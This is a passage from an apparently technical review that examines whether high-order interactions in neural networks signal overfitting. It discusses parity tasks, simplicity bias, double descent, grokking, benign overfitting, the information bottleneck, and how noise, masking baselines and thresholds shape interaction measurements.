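With AND effects alone, the strength of a k-bit parity at order j is $\binom{k}{j}2^j$. For ten bits, this is 20 at order 1, rises to 15,360 at order 7 and falls to 1,024 at order 10. Cheng and colleagues associate this spindle-shaped distribution with interactions that don't generalize, although the parity function isn't random. The spindle depends on the baseline. If masking set $z_i$ to 0, halfway between its two values, and the output were still the product, the parity would have one interaction, at the highest order. With either baseline, parity is complex by the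 group's measure but simple by any measure that counts Fourier terms or description length. So claims that networks prefer simple functions, or that complex functions fail on new data, have no definite meaning without a specified measure of complexity.

### A task on which only a complex function generalizes

Paren trained a transformer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain fully connected network, on parities. In one task, the inputs had 16 bits, and the label was the parity of eight of them. The network had to work out which eight. A rule that ignores any of these eight bits is right only half the time, so every rule that generalizes has an interaction among all eight. Both networks learned the parity from 8,000 examples, about an eighth of the 65,536 possible inputs, and made no errors on new ones.

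A preference for low orders can't explain this success. Sixteen bits have 14,893 subsets of at most six bits, counting the empty set. A function with a free weight for each subset can almost certainly fit 8,000 examples exactly, so the training data didn't require any interaction above order 6. Such a function would have had a lower maximum order than the parity and no correlation with it over all possible inputs, but the networks found the parity. Paren takes this as simplicity bias helping the network, which makes sense if "simple" means something like having a short description.

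When trained on fewer examples, the transformer memorized them instead of generalizing. With 18 input bits and 2,400 examples, it reached 99.3% accuracy in training but only 53.7% on new inputs. With 80,000 examples and proportionally more training, it reached 100% on both. By the same count as before, interactions of order 4 or less would have been enough to fit the 2,400 examples, while the parity needs order 9. The network that memorized may therefore have had simpler interactions than the one that generalized. Paren didn't measure the interactions, but doing so would directly test whether high order is a sign of overfitting.

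Ren, Gao and colleagues treat parity as an exception to their sparsity theorem, and it makes sense to limit the claim about generalization in the same way. The claim would then be that in natural data, such as photographs and sentences, the patterns that recur in new examples mostly involve few parts, so a network's complex interactions are more likely to be accidents of its training set. *Position* raises a similar possibility for simplicity bias in general. The real bias could be towards patterns that are frequent in the training data, with simple patterns being frequent because of nature or the way people collect data.

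This claim is more modest than a law about neural networks, but easier to defend. It implies that the relation between interaction order and generalization should change with the data. One could test this by training the same architecture on tasks that range from single-bit rules to parities and checking whether the similarity between training and test interactions still falls as order rises. It shouldn't fall on pure parities, provided the network has learned them.

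### When simple functions generalize worse

A preference for simple functions helps only if the simple function is the right one. Shah and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, trained networks on data with several features, each enough to predict the label perfectly. They shuffled features among the test examples to see which ones the networks used. The networks still ranked the examples perfectly after all the complex features were shuffled, but performance fell to about chance when only the simplest feature was shuffled. This happened in fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, including image networks trained on a dataset built from MNIST and CIFAR.

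A network like this is accurate until the simple feature stops predicting the label. For example, a hospital's mark in the corner of an X-ray may predict the diagnosis, but other hospitals don't use that mark. The loss gap wouldn't reveal the problem, because the usual test set has the same marks. The group's measures wouldn't reveal it either. An interaction that detects the mark would appear on both training and test data with the same sign, so it would count as generalizable, and it would also be of low order.

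Networks can also learn a simple function when the correct function would be best. Peters and colleagues trained transformers on inputs in which some bits were flipped at random, while the labels came from the clean inputs. If each bit flips with probability p, the expected value of a degree-k Fourier term shrinks by a factor of $(1-2p)^k$. At p = 0.1, a single bit keeps 80% of its value and a product of ten bits keeps 11%. The best predictor for noisy inputs is therefore often simpler than the function that produced the labels. The intuition is the same as in the group's regression argument, but here the noise is a known property of the data.

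The transformers mostly learned the simpler predictor. On 3,200 random functions of five to eight bits, they did nearly as well as possible on noisy inputs but usually failed to recover the true function, so they made avoidable errors on clean ones. Peters and colleagues then chose a function whose simpler alternative was only about equally good on noisy data, and the transformers still learned the alternative. They learned the true function only when training included an extra term, at the right strength, that rewarded sensitivity. (The paper's abstract says this term penalizes sensitivity, but the formula in the text rewards it, which fits the result.) Sparse parities were an exception, and transformers often learned them. Noise weakens a parity's single Fourier term without changing which answer is more likely, so the true function is also the best predictor for noisy inputs. The simpler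 predictors have an advantage only at fairly high noise levels, which natural data may not have.

Paren found a related trade-off. When some training labels were wrong, transformers learned the parity more reliably than MLPs, which tended to memorize the errors. But MLPs were better at learning large parities from clean data. In another experiment, five small parities each predicted the label 60% of the time and one larger parity predicted it perfectly. With 8,000 examples, both networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but struggled to use the larger parity when it depended on ten or more bits. With unlimited fresh examples, the MLP improved and the transformer often got worse. The transformer had about 35 times as many parameters, and the two networks had different learning rates and regularization, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

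*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to predict when simplicity helps. It treats learning as compression, which means minimizing the combined length of a description of the rule and a description of the data given the rule. Suppose a complex rule takes 500 more bits to describe than a shortcut but saves 0.1 bits on every example. After 5,000 examples, the complex rule gives the shorter total description. If the complex rule is the reliable one, more data makes the network more robust. If it is an unreliable cue that happens to be detailed, a smaller training set can keep the network from learning it. The group's account of overfitting resembles the second case, and the networks of Shah and colleagues are closer to the first.

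### What interactions add

Both views hold that, on natural data, networks learn simple patterns before more complex ones, and that the simple ones withstand noise better. They differ on the first phase of training, in which a network loses its initial complex interactions. Studies of simplicity bias measure how far a network has learned its target or its data, so they have no direct counterpart to this phase. Some of them assume instead that networks start out simple. Paren cites work by Valle-Pérez and colleagues which suggests that networks generalize because most settings of their parameters produce simple functions, whereas Zhang's group finds mostly middle-order interactions in untrained networks.

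Both accounts can be right. An untrained classifier might output 0.3 for every masked version of an image, with tiny random variations. It assigns the same class to all of them, which is the simplest possible function. But its interactions come only from the random variations, and they form a spindle once researchers rescale their strengths.

The main advantage of interactions is that they can be measured on each input. Computing a leap requires knowing the target function. Belrose and colleagues need many images to estimate the statistics of one class, and they built a dataset with 20,000 per class partly for this purpose. An order distribution can be computed from only the network and masked versions of a single input, so it can differ between two photographs of the same bird. This let the group report that complex interactions appear on some images and not on others, a difference that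 statistics for a whole class would have hidden.

Parity shows that an interaction's high order alone can't distinguish a learned rule from a memorized example. He and colleagues propose comparing the network with a second one, which should work better here. Two networks that learned the same parity from different examples would share all its interactions, while two that memorized different examples would probably share few.

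## The view that late training can simplify a network and improve it

Some networks get worse on new data and then, after much more training, get better again. In the three-phase account of He and colleagues, by contrast, training ends in overfitting, so continuing it has little benefit. Several theories attribute such recoveries to the network becoming simpler in some way. They use measures of simplicity other than interaction order, and no published experiment seems to have tracked interaction order through a recovery.

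### Double descent

Statisticians have traditionally expected test error to follow a U-shaped curve as a model grows, because small models miss real patterns and large ones fit chance patterns in their training data. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) found that test error often falls a second time, a pattern they named double descent. The error peaks near the interpolation threshold, the size at which the model can just fit every training example, then declines again, typically to below the bottom of the U.

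One experiment used networks with a single hidden layer, trained on 4,000 images of handwritten digits. The expected threshold for fitting these images was about one parameter per example and class, or 40,000 in total. A network of this design reaches that size at about 50 hidden neurons, which is where the threshold appeared. Another experiment used 10,000 digits and a simpler model that trains only its last layer. With 10,000 features, the model fitted the training data exactly but was useless on new digits. With more features, it did better than any of the smaller models.

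Belkin and colleagues explain this by arguing that a larger model can fit the same data in more ways, so training can find a smoother fit. They measure smoothness by the norm of the weights, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. In a small example with ten data points, the rescaled norm was about 695 for a model with 40 random features and about 159 for one with 4,000, so by this measure the larger model computes the simpler function.

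Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found the same shape when they varied training time instead of model size. They trained ResNet18 image classifiers of different widths on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs, with up to 20% of the labels wrong. In the largest networks, test error fell, rose around the time the network first fitted nearly all its training examples, including those with wrong labels, and then fell again. With 10% of the labels wrong, the final test error could be lower than the first minimum. Test error followed the traditional U in medium-sized networks, which only just fitted the training data by the end, and kept falling in the smallest ones.

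They say conventional wisdom divides training into a phase with a small generalization gap and a phase of overfitting, and they call this "not the complete picture". Cheng and colleagues divide training in much the same way, and their account does not allow for recovery from overfitting.

The two-phase interaction experiments may not have been able to show a second descent. Nakkiran and colleagues saw one over training time only in networks trained with at least 10% of the labels wrong, and in none of the settings they tested with clean labels. The two-phase experiments lasted at most 512 epochs and had wrong labels on at most 5% of the training examples. They also plot the loss gap, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues mostly plot test error, the share of wrong answers. Test error can fall while test loss rises if a network becomes more confident in its remaining mistakes, so a second descent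 in error doesn't have to narrow the loss gap.

It is also unclear whether a network becomes simpler during the second descent. Nakkiran and colleagues define the "effective model complexity" of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it reaches close to zero training error. Longer training raises this number, so by their measure complexity rises while test error falls. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) tracked the Jacobian norm, which reflects how strongly the output responds to small changes in the input. But in convolutional networks large enough to fit CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels wrong, this norm fell, rose and fell again over training, as test error did. Since Liu, Deng and colleagues found that complex interactions are especially sensitive to small changes in the input, the late fall in the norm may mean that those interactions weaken.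 This is only a hint, because a Jacobian describes small changes to the input and masking a patch is a much larger one.

### Fitting noise without harm

A network doesn't necessarily have to remove the errors it has memorized in order to do well on new data. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) studied when a model can fit noisy labels perfectly and still predict well. They consider a linear regression with more input variables than examples. Many sets of weights then fit the training data exactly, and the regression uses the set with the smallest norm. If the noise in the labels has variance σ², it adds an error on new data of roughly

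$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k^*}{n} + \frac{n}{R}\right),$$

where n is the number of examples, k\* is the number of directions in which the inputs vary strongly, and R is the effective number of remaining, weak directions.

With 100 examples, 5 strong directions and 10,000 equally weak ones, the bracket is 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06, so ignoring constants, the noise adds little error. The weights have to fit the noise, but they can spread it over thousands of directions that hardly affect a prediction. The weak directions must also have a small total variance, or they will distort the useful part of the fit.

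This theory doesn't extend easily to deep networks. *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025) reports that benign overfitting is far less well understood beyond linear regression, even for linear classifiers. According to *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022), it generally doesn't occur in linear regression either, unless the average label is a linear function of the inputs.

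A linear regression on the input variables outputs a sum of contributions from single variables, so every interaction has order 1. It can still overfit severely when it has about as many variables as examples, and adding more variables can then reduce its test error. This example doesn't refute the group's claim, which is about deep networks, but it shows that overfitting and recovery can both happen without a change in order.

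### Grokking

The most striking late improvements come from small artificial tasks. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small transformer on tables of operations such as division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96 like the hours on a clock. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the network couldn't tell that 5 comes after 4. It trained on half of the table and was tested on the rest. Within 1,000 steps, its accuracy on the training half was close to perfect. On the other half, it showed very little sign of generalizing until about step 100,000 and needed close to a million steps to reach near-perfect accuracy. Power and colleagues call this delayed generalization "grokking". It is also a case of double descent, because the test loss rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 before it fell.

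The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. In another task, where the network learned to combine rearrangements of five objects and trained on 25% to 30% of the table, removing 1% of the training data made the typical delay 40% to 50% longer. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes to training. On some operations, the network never generalized within the allotted time, even when it trained on 95% of the table.

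To find out what happens during the delay, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a trained network computes its answers. Their main example was a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, with weight decay. The finished network treats each number as a rotation around a circle. It computes sines and cosines of the two numbers a and b at five frequencies w, and combines them using identities such as

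$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb).$$

The network's score for each possible answer c is a sum of terms of the form cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the right answer. Each frequency w is a multiple of 2π/113, so adding 113 brings the rotation back to the same point, just as sums wrap around at 113 in modular addition. The loss rose sharply when Nanda and colleagues removed any of the five frequencies from the network's output, but fell by 70% when they removed almost everything else.

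They then checked how much the network relied on these frequencies earlier in training. They measured the loss with only the five frequencies kept, and the loss on the training data with those frequencies removed. Both measures changed gradually, and together they divide training into three phases.

| Epochs | Phase | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Memorization | The training loss falls, but the network doesn't use the five frequencies |
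| 1,400–9,400 | Circuit formation | The network comes to rely on the five frequencies, while the test loss stays high |
| 9,400–14,000 | Cleanup | The weights shrink sharply and the test loss drops |

The test loss therefore drops only after the network has learned the rule. Until it drops, the memorized answers interfere with the rule on new pairs. The rule fits the training pairs equally well with smaller weights, so weight decay favours it and removes the memorized answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes this as a competition between two circuits.

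The idea also correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network's test accuracy falls from high back to low. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) credits the idea to Varma and colleagues.

Weight decay can't be the whole explanation. Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked only with weight decay or some other form of regularization, but Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their million-step run. Nakkiran and colleagues also used none in most of their double-descent experiments.

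Grokking shows that a loss gap can close after it widens. In the network that learned addition, the gap opened early, stayed wide for thousands of epochs and then closed. If the gap defines the overfitting phase, this network entered that phase and later left it.

### Modular addition in terms of interactions

If the two numbers in this task are the input variables and the equals sign is never masked, there are only four masked inputs, and no interaction can have an order above 2.

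Suppose a network has learned the rule and gives the right answer a probability p of 99.9%. Its output, log(p/(1 − p)), is then 6.9. With one number masked, all 113 answers are equally likely, so an ideal network would give each a probability of 1/113, and its output would be −4.7. Masking both numbers gives the same output.

Suppose another network has only memorized its training pairs. The training set has about 34 pairs for each value of a, all with different sums. With b masked, this network might divide its probability equally among those 34 answers, giving the right one a probability of 1/34 and an output of −3.5.

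| | Learned rule | Memorized table |
|---|---|---|
| Output with both numbers masked | −4.7 | −4.7 |
| Output with one number present | −4.7 | −3.5 |
| Output with both numbers present | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| AND effect of each number alone | 0 | 1.2 |
| AND effect of the pair | 11.6 | 9.2 |

On a training pair, the main effect is at order 2 in both networks. The memorized table has a slightly lower average order, 1.8 instead of 2. These figures are idealized, because real networks aren't trained on masked inputs and may respond to them differently. But if neither number in the pair is enough to determine the answer, any network that answers correctly needs a strong effect for the pair, however it arrived at its answer.

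The measure of He and colleagues could also fail here. Their second network would train on the other 70% of the pairs and would probably learn the rule, since Nanda and colleagues found that the delay disappears with enough data. On a pair from the original training set, the interaction would then have the same strong, positive effect in this network as in one that had only memorized the pair, so the memorized interaction would count as generalizable. Testing both networks on a pair that the first hasn't seen would avoid this mistake, because memorizing other pairs wouldn't lead a network to favour the right answer there.

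Other measures do distinguish the two solutions. The rule needs only five frequencies, whereas Nanda and colleagues expect memorized answers to be spread over many. The rule also needs smaller weights. In this task, the network does become simpler during the cleanup, but order does not measure that change.

### Fitting first and compressing later

The information-bottleneck theory, which influenced the 2020 distillation study by Cheng, Chen and colleagues, also holds that networks simplify late in training. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) measured how many bits each layer carries about the input and about the label. Their inputs had 12 binary variables, or 4,096 patterns, so a layer that kept everything about the input would carry 12 bits. The label depended only on which of 64 groups a pattern belonged to, so a layer could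 discard at least half of the information about the input without losing any information about the label.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) reported a short fitting phase, in which the layers gain information about the label, and a much longer compression phase, in which they lose information about the input. They believed that compression is largely why deep networks don't overfit. They attributed compression to the noise in SGD, which moves the weights almost at random once the training error is small.

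Saxe and colleagues challenged these claims in 2018. According to *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020), they found compression in networks with tanh neurons, which the original study had used, but not in ReLU networks. A linear network generalized well without compressing. The tanh networks compressed even when each step used the whole training set, so the randomness of SGD couldn't be the cause.

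The difference between tanh and ReLU networks probably comes from how information was measured. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided each neuron's output range, from −1 to 1, into 30 bins. As the weights grow, the outputs of tanh neurons crowd towards the two ends of the range. More inputs then fall into the same bins, so the measured information drops. ReLU outputs have no upper limit and don't crowd in this way.

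The dispute then turned to how mutual information was measured. Saxe and colleagues were accused of not knowing how to estimate it, in a response quoted in *Information Bottleneck* (2021). *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) used a different estimator and found that ReLU networks with the same design compressed in some runs but not in others. The average over 50 runs had no distinct phases. *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) also found no clear large-scale compression phase, and the number of phases seemed to vary between layers. The evidence therefore doesn't support a general rule that networks fit first and compress later.

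The two-phase account reverses this order, with the network discarding interactions before it learns more complex ones. But the two theories measure different things, so they could both be right about the same network. A layer that keeps only the parity of ten random bits has discarded nine bits of information, yet its output has an interaction among all ten variables. A network could therefore compress its inputs while its interactions become more complex. The 2019 study also found ReLU networks in which compression came first, which is closer to the order in the two-phase account.

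### How much these effects matter

Some researchers argue that double descent needs no new theory. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it to work by Opper about three decades before Belkin and colleagues and shows it in a linear model as well as a ResNet-18. The paper argues that double descent occurs because larger models can be more compressible, meaning they have shorter descriptions, while fitting the data about as well. Older theory already covers this case with PAC-Bayes bounds, which use the training error and a penalty for complexity to give an upper limit on the error on new data. These bounds can follow the second descent.

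*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) questions the practical importance of double descent. The curve appears when researchers measure complexity by counting parameters, which may be a poor measure for neural networks. Researchers no longer expect the curve with early stopping, which may explain why it generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size. The paper still considers double descent useful because it has led to new methods and made researchers reconsider basic assumptions. Nakkiran and colleagues also acknowledge that many of the effects they report often disappear with optimal early stopping. This weakens the objection to the interaction account, because the account might hold for ordinary training even if it fails after thousands of epochs on noisy labels.

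Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced grokking on image, language and molecule tasks and eliminated it on algorithmic ones. In their explanation, the training loss is low for any sufficiently large weights, but the test loss is low only for weights of intermediate size. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit its training data long before its weights shrink enough for it to generalize. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) shows that penalties on properties other than weight size can also produce grokking, including one that favours parameters equal to zero. It also cites work arguing that the sudden jump can be an artifact of measuring accuracy, which doesn't register gradual progress towards a correct answer.

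*The Order Is The Message* (2026) compares two training runs that differed only in the order of the examples. With one systematic order, the network generalized from the first epoch without memorizing beforehand, whereas with a random order it memorized the training data and didn't generalize within 5,000 epochs. The paper doesn't offer example order as a universal explanation of grokking, which also occurs when every step uses all the examples. But the result suggests that a network can learn a general rule without a later cleanup.

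Grokking also occurs outside neural networks. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports it in linear regression, and *To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves that it can occur in ridge regression. If the regression variables are the input variables, all interactions in these models have order 1 throughout training.

### What each view predicts for interaction order

The predictions in this table are inferences from the theories, except for the first half of the first row, which He and colleagues state themselves.

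| View | Interaction order during a second descent |
|---|---|
| Three phases of training | Order rises late in training, so there should be no second descent |
| Complex interactions generalize worse | Order falls as test error falls |
| Training as a gradual fall in noise | Order keeps rising or levels off |
| Late training finds a smoother function | Order falls, if smoother functions have weaker complex interactions |
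| Networks learn simple patterns first | Order may rise while test error falls, if the late patterns are complex but general |
| Benign overfitting | Order needn't change, because the memorized errors stop affecting new inputs |
| Grokking on modular addition | The main effect stays at order 2 |

The group's claims lead to different predictions about late training. If complex interactions make a network generalize badly, a network whose generalization recovers should lose some of them. But in the regression of Ren, Zhang and colleagues, falling noise lets the network express more complex interactions, and nothing later removes them. A late fall in order would therefore support the link between complexity and poor generalization but count against the noise argument as an account of all of training. If order kept rising while test error fell, the noise argument could still hold, but high order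 would no longer be a reliable sign of overfitting.

A network that fits its wrong labels perfectly probably still needs complex interactions on the mislabelled training images, even after test error has fallen. On new images, those interactions could weaken or cancel out. Interaction order might therefore stay high on the mislabelled training images and fall on the test images, and an average over all inputs could hide both outcomes.

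## Whether the effect of order lies in the network or in the measurement

The group's case against complex interactions comes largely from curves that change with order. Some of these curves might look the same even if order had no bearing on generalization, because a set's order affects how precisely researchers can measure its interaction and how many other sets compete with it. The masking method can also change the order at which a pattern appears.

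### Noise that grows with order

According to the lemma behind the regression argument, if the outputs have independent errors with variance σ², the error in the AND effect of k variables has variance $2^k\sigma^2$. The standard deviation of this error is therefore 32 times that of a single output's error for an effect of ten variables, but only about 1.4 times for an effect of one variable.

A trained network normally gives the same output for the same image, so the errors in the Jaccard test come mainly from the choice of images. Two sets of photographs of the same kind of bird will have slightly different average effects, even if the network trained on neither.

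Suppose that every interaction generalizes perfectly, so its true average is the same on training and test data. The true averages follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 at every order, and the choice of images adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each average output. If r is the correlation between the measured training and test averages, the expected similarity is about

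$$\frac{2-\sqrt{2-2r}}{2+\sqrt{2-2r}}, \qquad r = \frac{1}{1+2^k\sigma^2}.$$

| Order | Standard deviation of the error in the effect | Similarity of training and test data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 0.19 |

Similarity falls steeply with order, even though complex interactions generalize as well as simple ones. Pure noise would score about 0.17, so at order 10 the test can barely distinguish an interaction that generalizes perfectly from one that arose by chance.

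The best reply is that the errors are probably not independent. A photograph that is easy to classify with three patches masked is probably also easy with four. When the errors on similar masks are strongly correlated, the noise can even shrink as order rises. But similarity depends on the size of the noise relative to the true average, which is often small for complex interactions. If the noise stayed at 0.14 while the typical true average fell from 1 to 0.1, similarity would still fall from 0.82 to 0.27.

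Sparsity is evidence against strong noise within a single input. If every output had an independent error of 1% of the difference between the full and fully masked outputs, the typical error in an interaction of order 5 would be 5.7% of that difference. About 60% of the 252 sets of that order would then pass a 3% salience threshold by chance. The language models that Ren, Gao and colleagues tested had only a few dozen salient interactions per sentence, with a slightly different threshold, so their outputs can't contain much noise of this kind. Differences between inputs could still lower the similarity of the averages.

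The result on wrong labels is also less vulnerable to noise, because Zhang and colleagues compared the strength of interactions on two groups of images instead of matching averages. However, they mislabelled the images on which an already trained network was least confident, giving each one the label the network ranked second. The complex interactions on these images could therefore come from their difficulty as well as from the wrong labels. Measuring interactions on equally difficult images with correct labels would separate the two explanations.

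#### The split-half control

A simple control for the noise would be to split the training images of a class into two halves and compute the similarity between the halves at each order. The network trained on both halves, so any fall in similarity as order increases must come from the choice of images or the measurement. If the similarity between training and test images falls faster than the similarity between the halves, the extra fall is evidence that complex interactions generalize worse.

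Zhang and colleagues report no such control, and the similarity curves of Cheng and colleagues also compare training images only with test images. The omission matters most for the bird dataset CUB-200-2011, which both papers used in this test. It has only about 30 training and 30 test images per species, so each average is rather imprecise.

### One simple rule can look like many complex ones

An OR among ten variables becomes 1,023 AND effects, each of size 1, if one uses only ANDs. The strength at order k is then the number of sets of that order:

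$$10,\ 45,\ 120,\ 210,\ 252,\ 210,\ 120,\ 45,\ 10,\ 1.$$

This is the same spindle-shaped distribution that Zhang and colleagues derived for random interactions in an untrained network. A network that had learned one reliable rule, such as that any of ten words signals a bad film review, would therefore have its interactions distributed across orders in the same way as random ones.

Extracting AND and OR interactions together largely solves this problem, since a single OR interaction can replace all 1,023 effects. But the group gives this OR an order of 10, even though one word is enough to trigger it. Removing any one of ten variables eliminates an AND among them, while an OR remains as long as one variable is present. Order is a poor measure of fragility for ORs, and plots that add the two kinds together can hide this difference. Ren, Zhang and colleagues report how well their theory fits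 the AND interactions alone, so separate plots are feasible.

Rules between AND and OR are harder to describe. Suppose a review is bad if it contains at least two of ten words. With AND effects alone, the total strength is 4,097 and peaks at order 6. Using OR effects alone reduces the total to 19, but all of it is at orders 9 and 10. A mixture might do better still. Joint extraction can thus make a description much shorter without making its order low, even when two words are enough to satisfy the rule.

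#### How far sparsity carries over to ANDs and ORs together

*Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024) states that no proof of sparsity exists for AND and OR interactions used together. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* argues that the proof for ANDs also covers ORs, because swapping the present and masked states turns one into the other. But the swap also changes the conditions of the proof. For ANDs, the third condition limits how much of the output is lost when only a few variables remain. For ORs, it requires that the output fall by a certain amount when a few variables are masked. A network with good backup cues may meet the AND version of the condition but fail the OR version, because its output hardly changes when one cue is missing.

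The experimental evidence is stronger than the proof. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* reports about 21.8 salient AND and OR interactions per MNIST image. The optimizer that looks for small total effects can't produce this much sparsity from arbitrary outputs, because with ten variables, an exact fit to random outputs would almost always need at least 1,023 non-zero effects, however they were divided between ANDs and ORs.

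The group also lets the optimizer remove small errors from the outputs. Ren, Zhang and colleagues note that such errors can strongly affect the extracted interactions, especially complex ones. They let the optimizer correct each output by up to 2% of the difference between the full and fully masked outputs. With AND effects alone, corrections of this size can change an order-1 effect by up to 4% of that difference, and an order-10 effect by up to 20 times that difference.

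The optimizer mainly uses this freedom to remove effects that cancel one another out. It can't delete everything complex, because the remaining effects must still reproduce each output to within 2%. Some of the canceling effects are probably errors, but the group also treats complex interactions that cancel out as a sign of overfitting, so the correction may remove some of the overfitting that the researchers want to measure.

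### What counts as absent

All these measurements depend on the value that replaces a masked variable. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, tested whether common replacements remove a variable's influence. They reported the effects that survived masking or appeared because of it as a ratio, where lower is better.

| Replacement for a masked variable | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
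|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Average value | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blurred version of the image | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Values likely to occur given the rest of the image | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned value | 0.22 | 0.12 |

Zero was the worst replacement value on MNIST but better than the average value on CIFAR-10, so neither is a safe default. The learned values had the lowest ratios on both datasets, which is partly expected because Ren, Zhou and colleagues define the best replacement as the one that gives the simplest set of interactions. If researchers choose replacements by this criterion and then find few interactions, some of the sparsity comes from their choice.

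The function $w(x_p-2)(x_q-3)$, with $x_p=3$ and $x_q=4$, shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. Ren, Zhou and colleagues treat 2 and 3 as the correct baselines, since setting either variable to its baseline makes the product zero. With these baselines, the only interaction is between p and q, and its effect is w.

Setting both baselines to 1 instead gives p an effect of −4w, q an effect of −3w and the pair an effect of 6w, plus a constant of 2w. These still add up to w, but the total interaction strength rises from w to 13w, and more than half of it is now at order 1. The Shapley values change from 0.5w for each variable to −w for p and 0 for q.

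Ren, Zhou and colleagues prove a general version for products of this kind. If m′ of the variables in an interaction among s variables have the wrong baseline, the interaction can split into as many as $2^{m'}$ effects. The number of effects at order k is

$$\binom{m'}{k-s+m'}.$$

When all ten variables in an interaction have the wrong baseline, the effects again have the spindle-shaped distribution across orders that an OR or random noise produces. Unlike noise, a wrong baseline adds effects only at lower orders, so it never raises the highest order of a pattern.

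This could affect the two-phase curves, because the best baseline depends on the network, and the network changes during training. If a fixed baseline becomes a better match for the network, a complex interaction that had been split into simpler ones could reappear at its full order. The measured order would then rise even though the network hadn't learned a new complex pattern. No one knows how large this effect is, because Ren, Zhou and colleagues measured leftover effects in trained networks, not changes in order during training.

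The dynamics experiments represented absence with zeros in a layer's output after ReLU, where zero means that a neuron is inactive. This is arguably better than using a black patch in a photograph. But an empty patch of sky may still activate some neurons, so an all-zero cell may be unlike anything the later layers normally receive. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 ratios in the table may therefore not apply to these experiments.

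The interactions do depend on what is in an image, whatever flaws the baselines have. Ren, Zhou and colleagues found far fewer salient interactions on white noise than on ordinary images.

### Ten patches and a threshold

For most of the image datasets, the researchers drew ten cells at random from the central 36 of a 64-cell grid, which can be done in about 254 million ways. An interaction between two central cells appears at order 2 in only the 7% of samples that include both cells. In another 41%, the sample includes one of the cells and the other always stays in place, so the interaction appears at order 1. In the rest, the sample includes neither cell, and the interaction becomes part of the constant.

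Sampling also lowers the measured order of larger interactions. An interaction among 18 central cells has a measured order of 5 on average. Interactions among more cells still tend to have higher measured orders, so sampling shouldn't reverse the comparison between simple and complex ones. But it makes the comparison less precise, because an effect measured as order 1 can include patterns that need a large part of the image. Repeating the measurement with several samples of cells from the same image would show how stable the order profile is.

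The salience threshold can change the profile more abruptly. Suppose that the average difference between the full and fully masked outputs is 1 and that each of the 252 sets of order 5 has an effect of 0.025. The strength at order 5 is then 6.3 with the 2% threshold of Cheng and colleagues, but zero with the 3% threshold of Ren, Zhang and colleagues. The middle orders are the most sensitive to this choice because they contain the most sets.

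Real effects are less uniform than this. Ren, Gao and colleagues sorted the interactions of many networks, including residual networks and networks for tabular data, by strength. They found a few strong effects and a long tail close to zero. If few effects lie between two thresholds, the choice between them hardly matters. This is easier to establish for a finished network than for one still in training, so the best safeguard is to plot the two-phase curves at several thresholds and with no threshold, using both raw and rescaled strength.

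### Sparsity and overfitting at the same time

The sparsity theorem assumes that a network has no interactions above some order M, yet the group also says that overfitted networks learn complex interactions. Ren, Gao and colleagues defend the assumption with the example of an AND among 100 variables, which they consider an overfitted pattern that networks don't commonly learn. Ren, Zhang and colleagues also call extremely complex interactions unlikely, but say that a fully trained network probably has some high-order interactions that correspond to overfitting.

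These claims are compatible if M is high enough. In the ten-variable experiments M was 9, which left room for overfitting at orders 5 to 9. But setting M that high makes the assumption weak, so it does little to explain why interactions are sparse. The explanation depends mostly on the other two conditions, which require that the average output rise as more variables are present and that a few variables already produce a reasonable share of it.

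The last of these conditions favours simple interactions from the start. The average output with one variable present, measured from the fully masked output, is the average of the single-variable effects. If this average is zero while the full output is positive, no exponent p can satisfy the condition. A network that recognized an image only through an AND among five patches would therefore fail the condition, even though it had only one interaction.

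A memorized image may come close to this case. Suppose its score rises by 4 when every variable is present but by only 0.001 on average when one is present. The exponent p must then be at least 3.6, and $10^{3.6}$ is about 4,000, which is more than the number of possible interactions. So the theorem is least informative for the inputs on which overfitting is most likely. A memorized image could still have few interactions, but only measurement can show this.

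Ren, Gao and colleagues allow for special cases in which many high-order interactions appear, but argue that these cases don't undermine the proof because a large group of such interactions can amount to one simple effect. This reply works for sparsity, but it weakens the link between order and overfitting because it implies that many complex interactions may be a long description of something simple.

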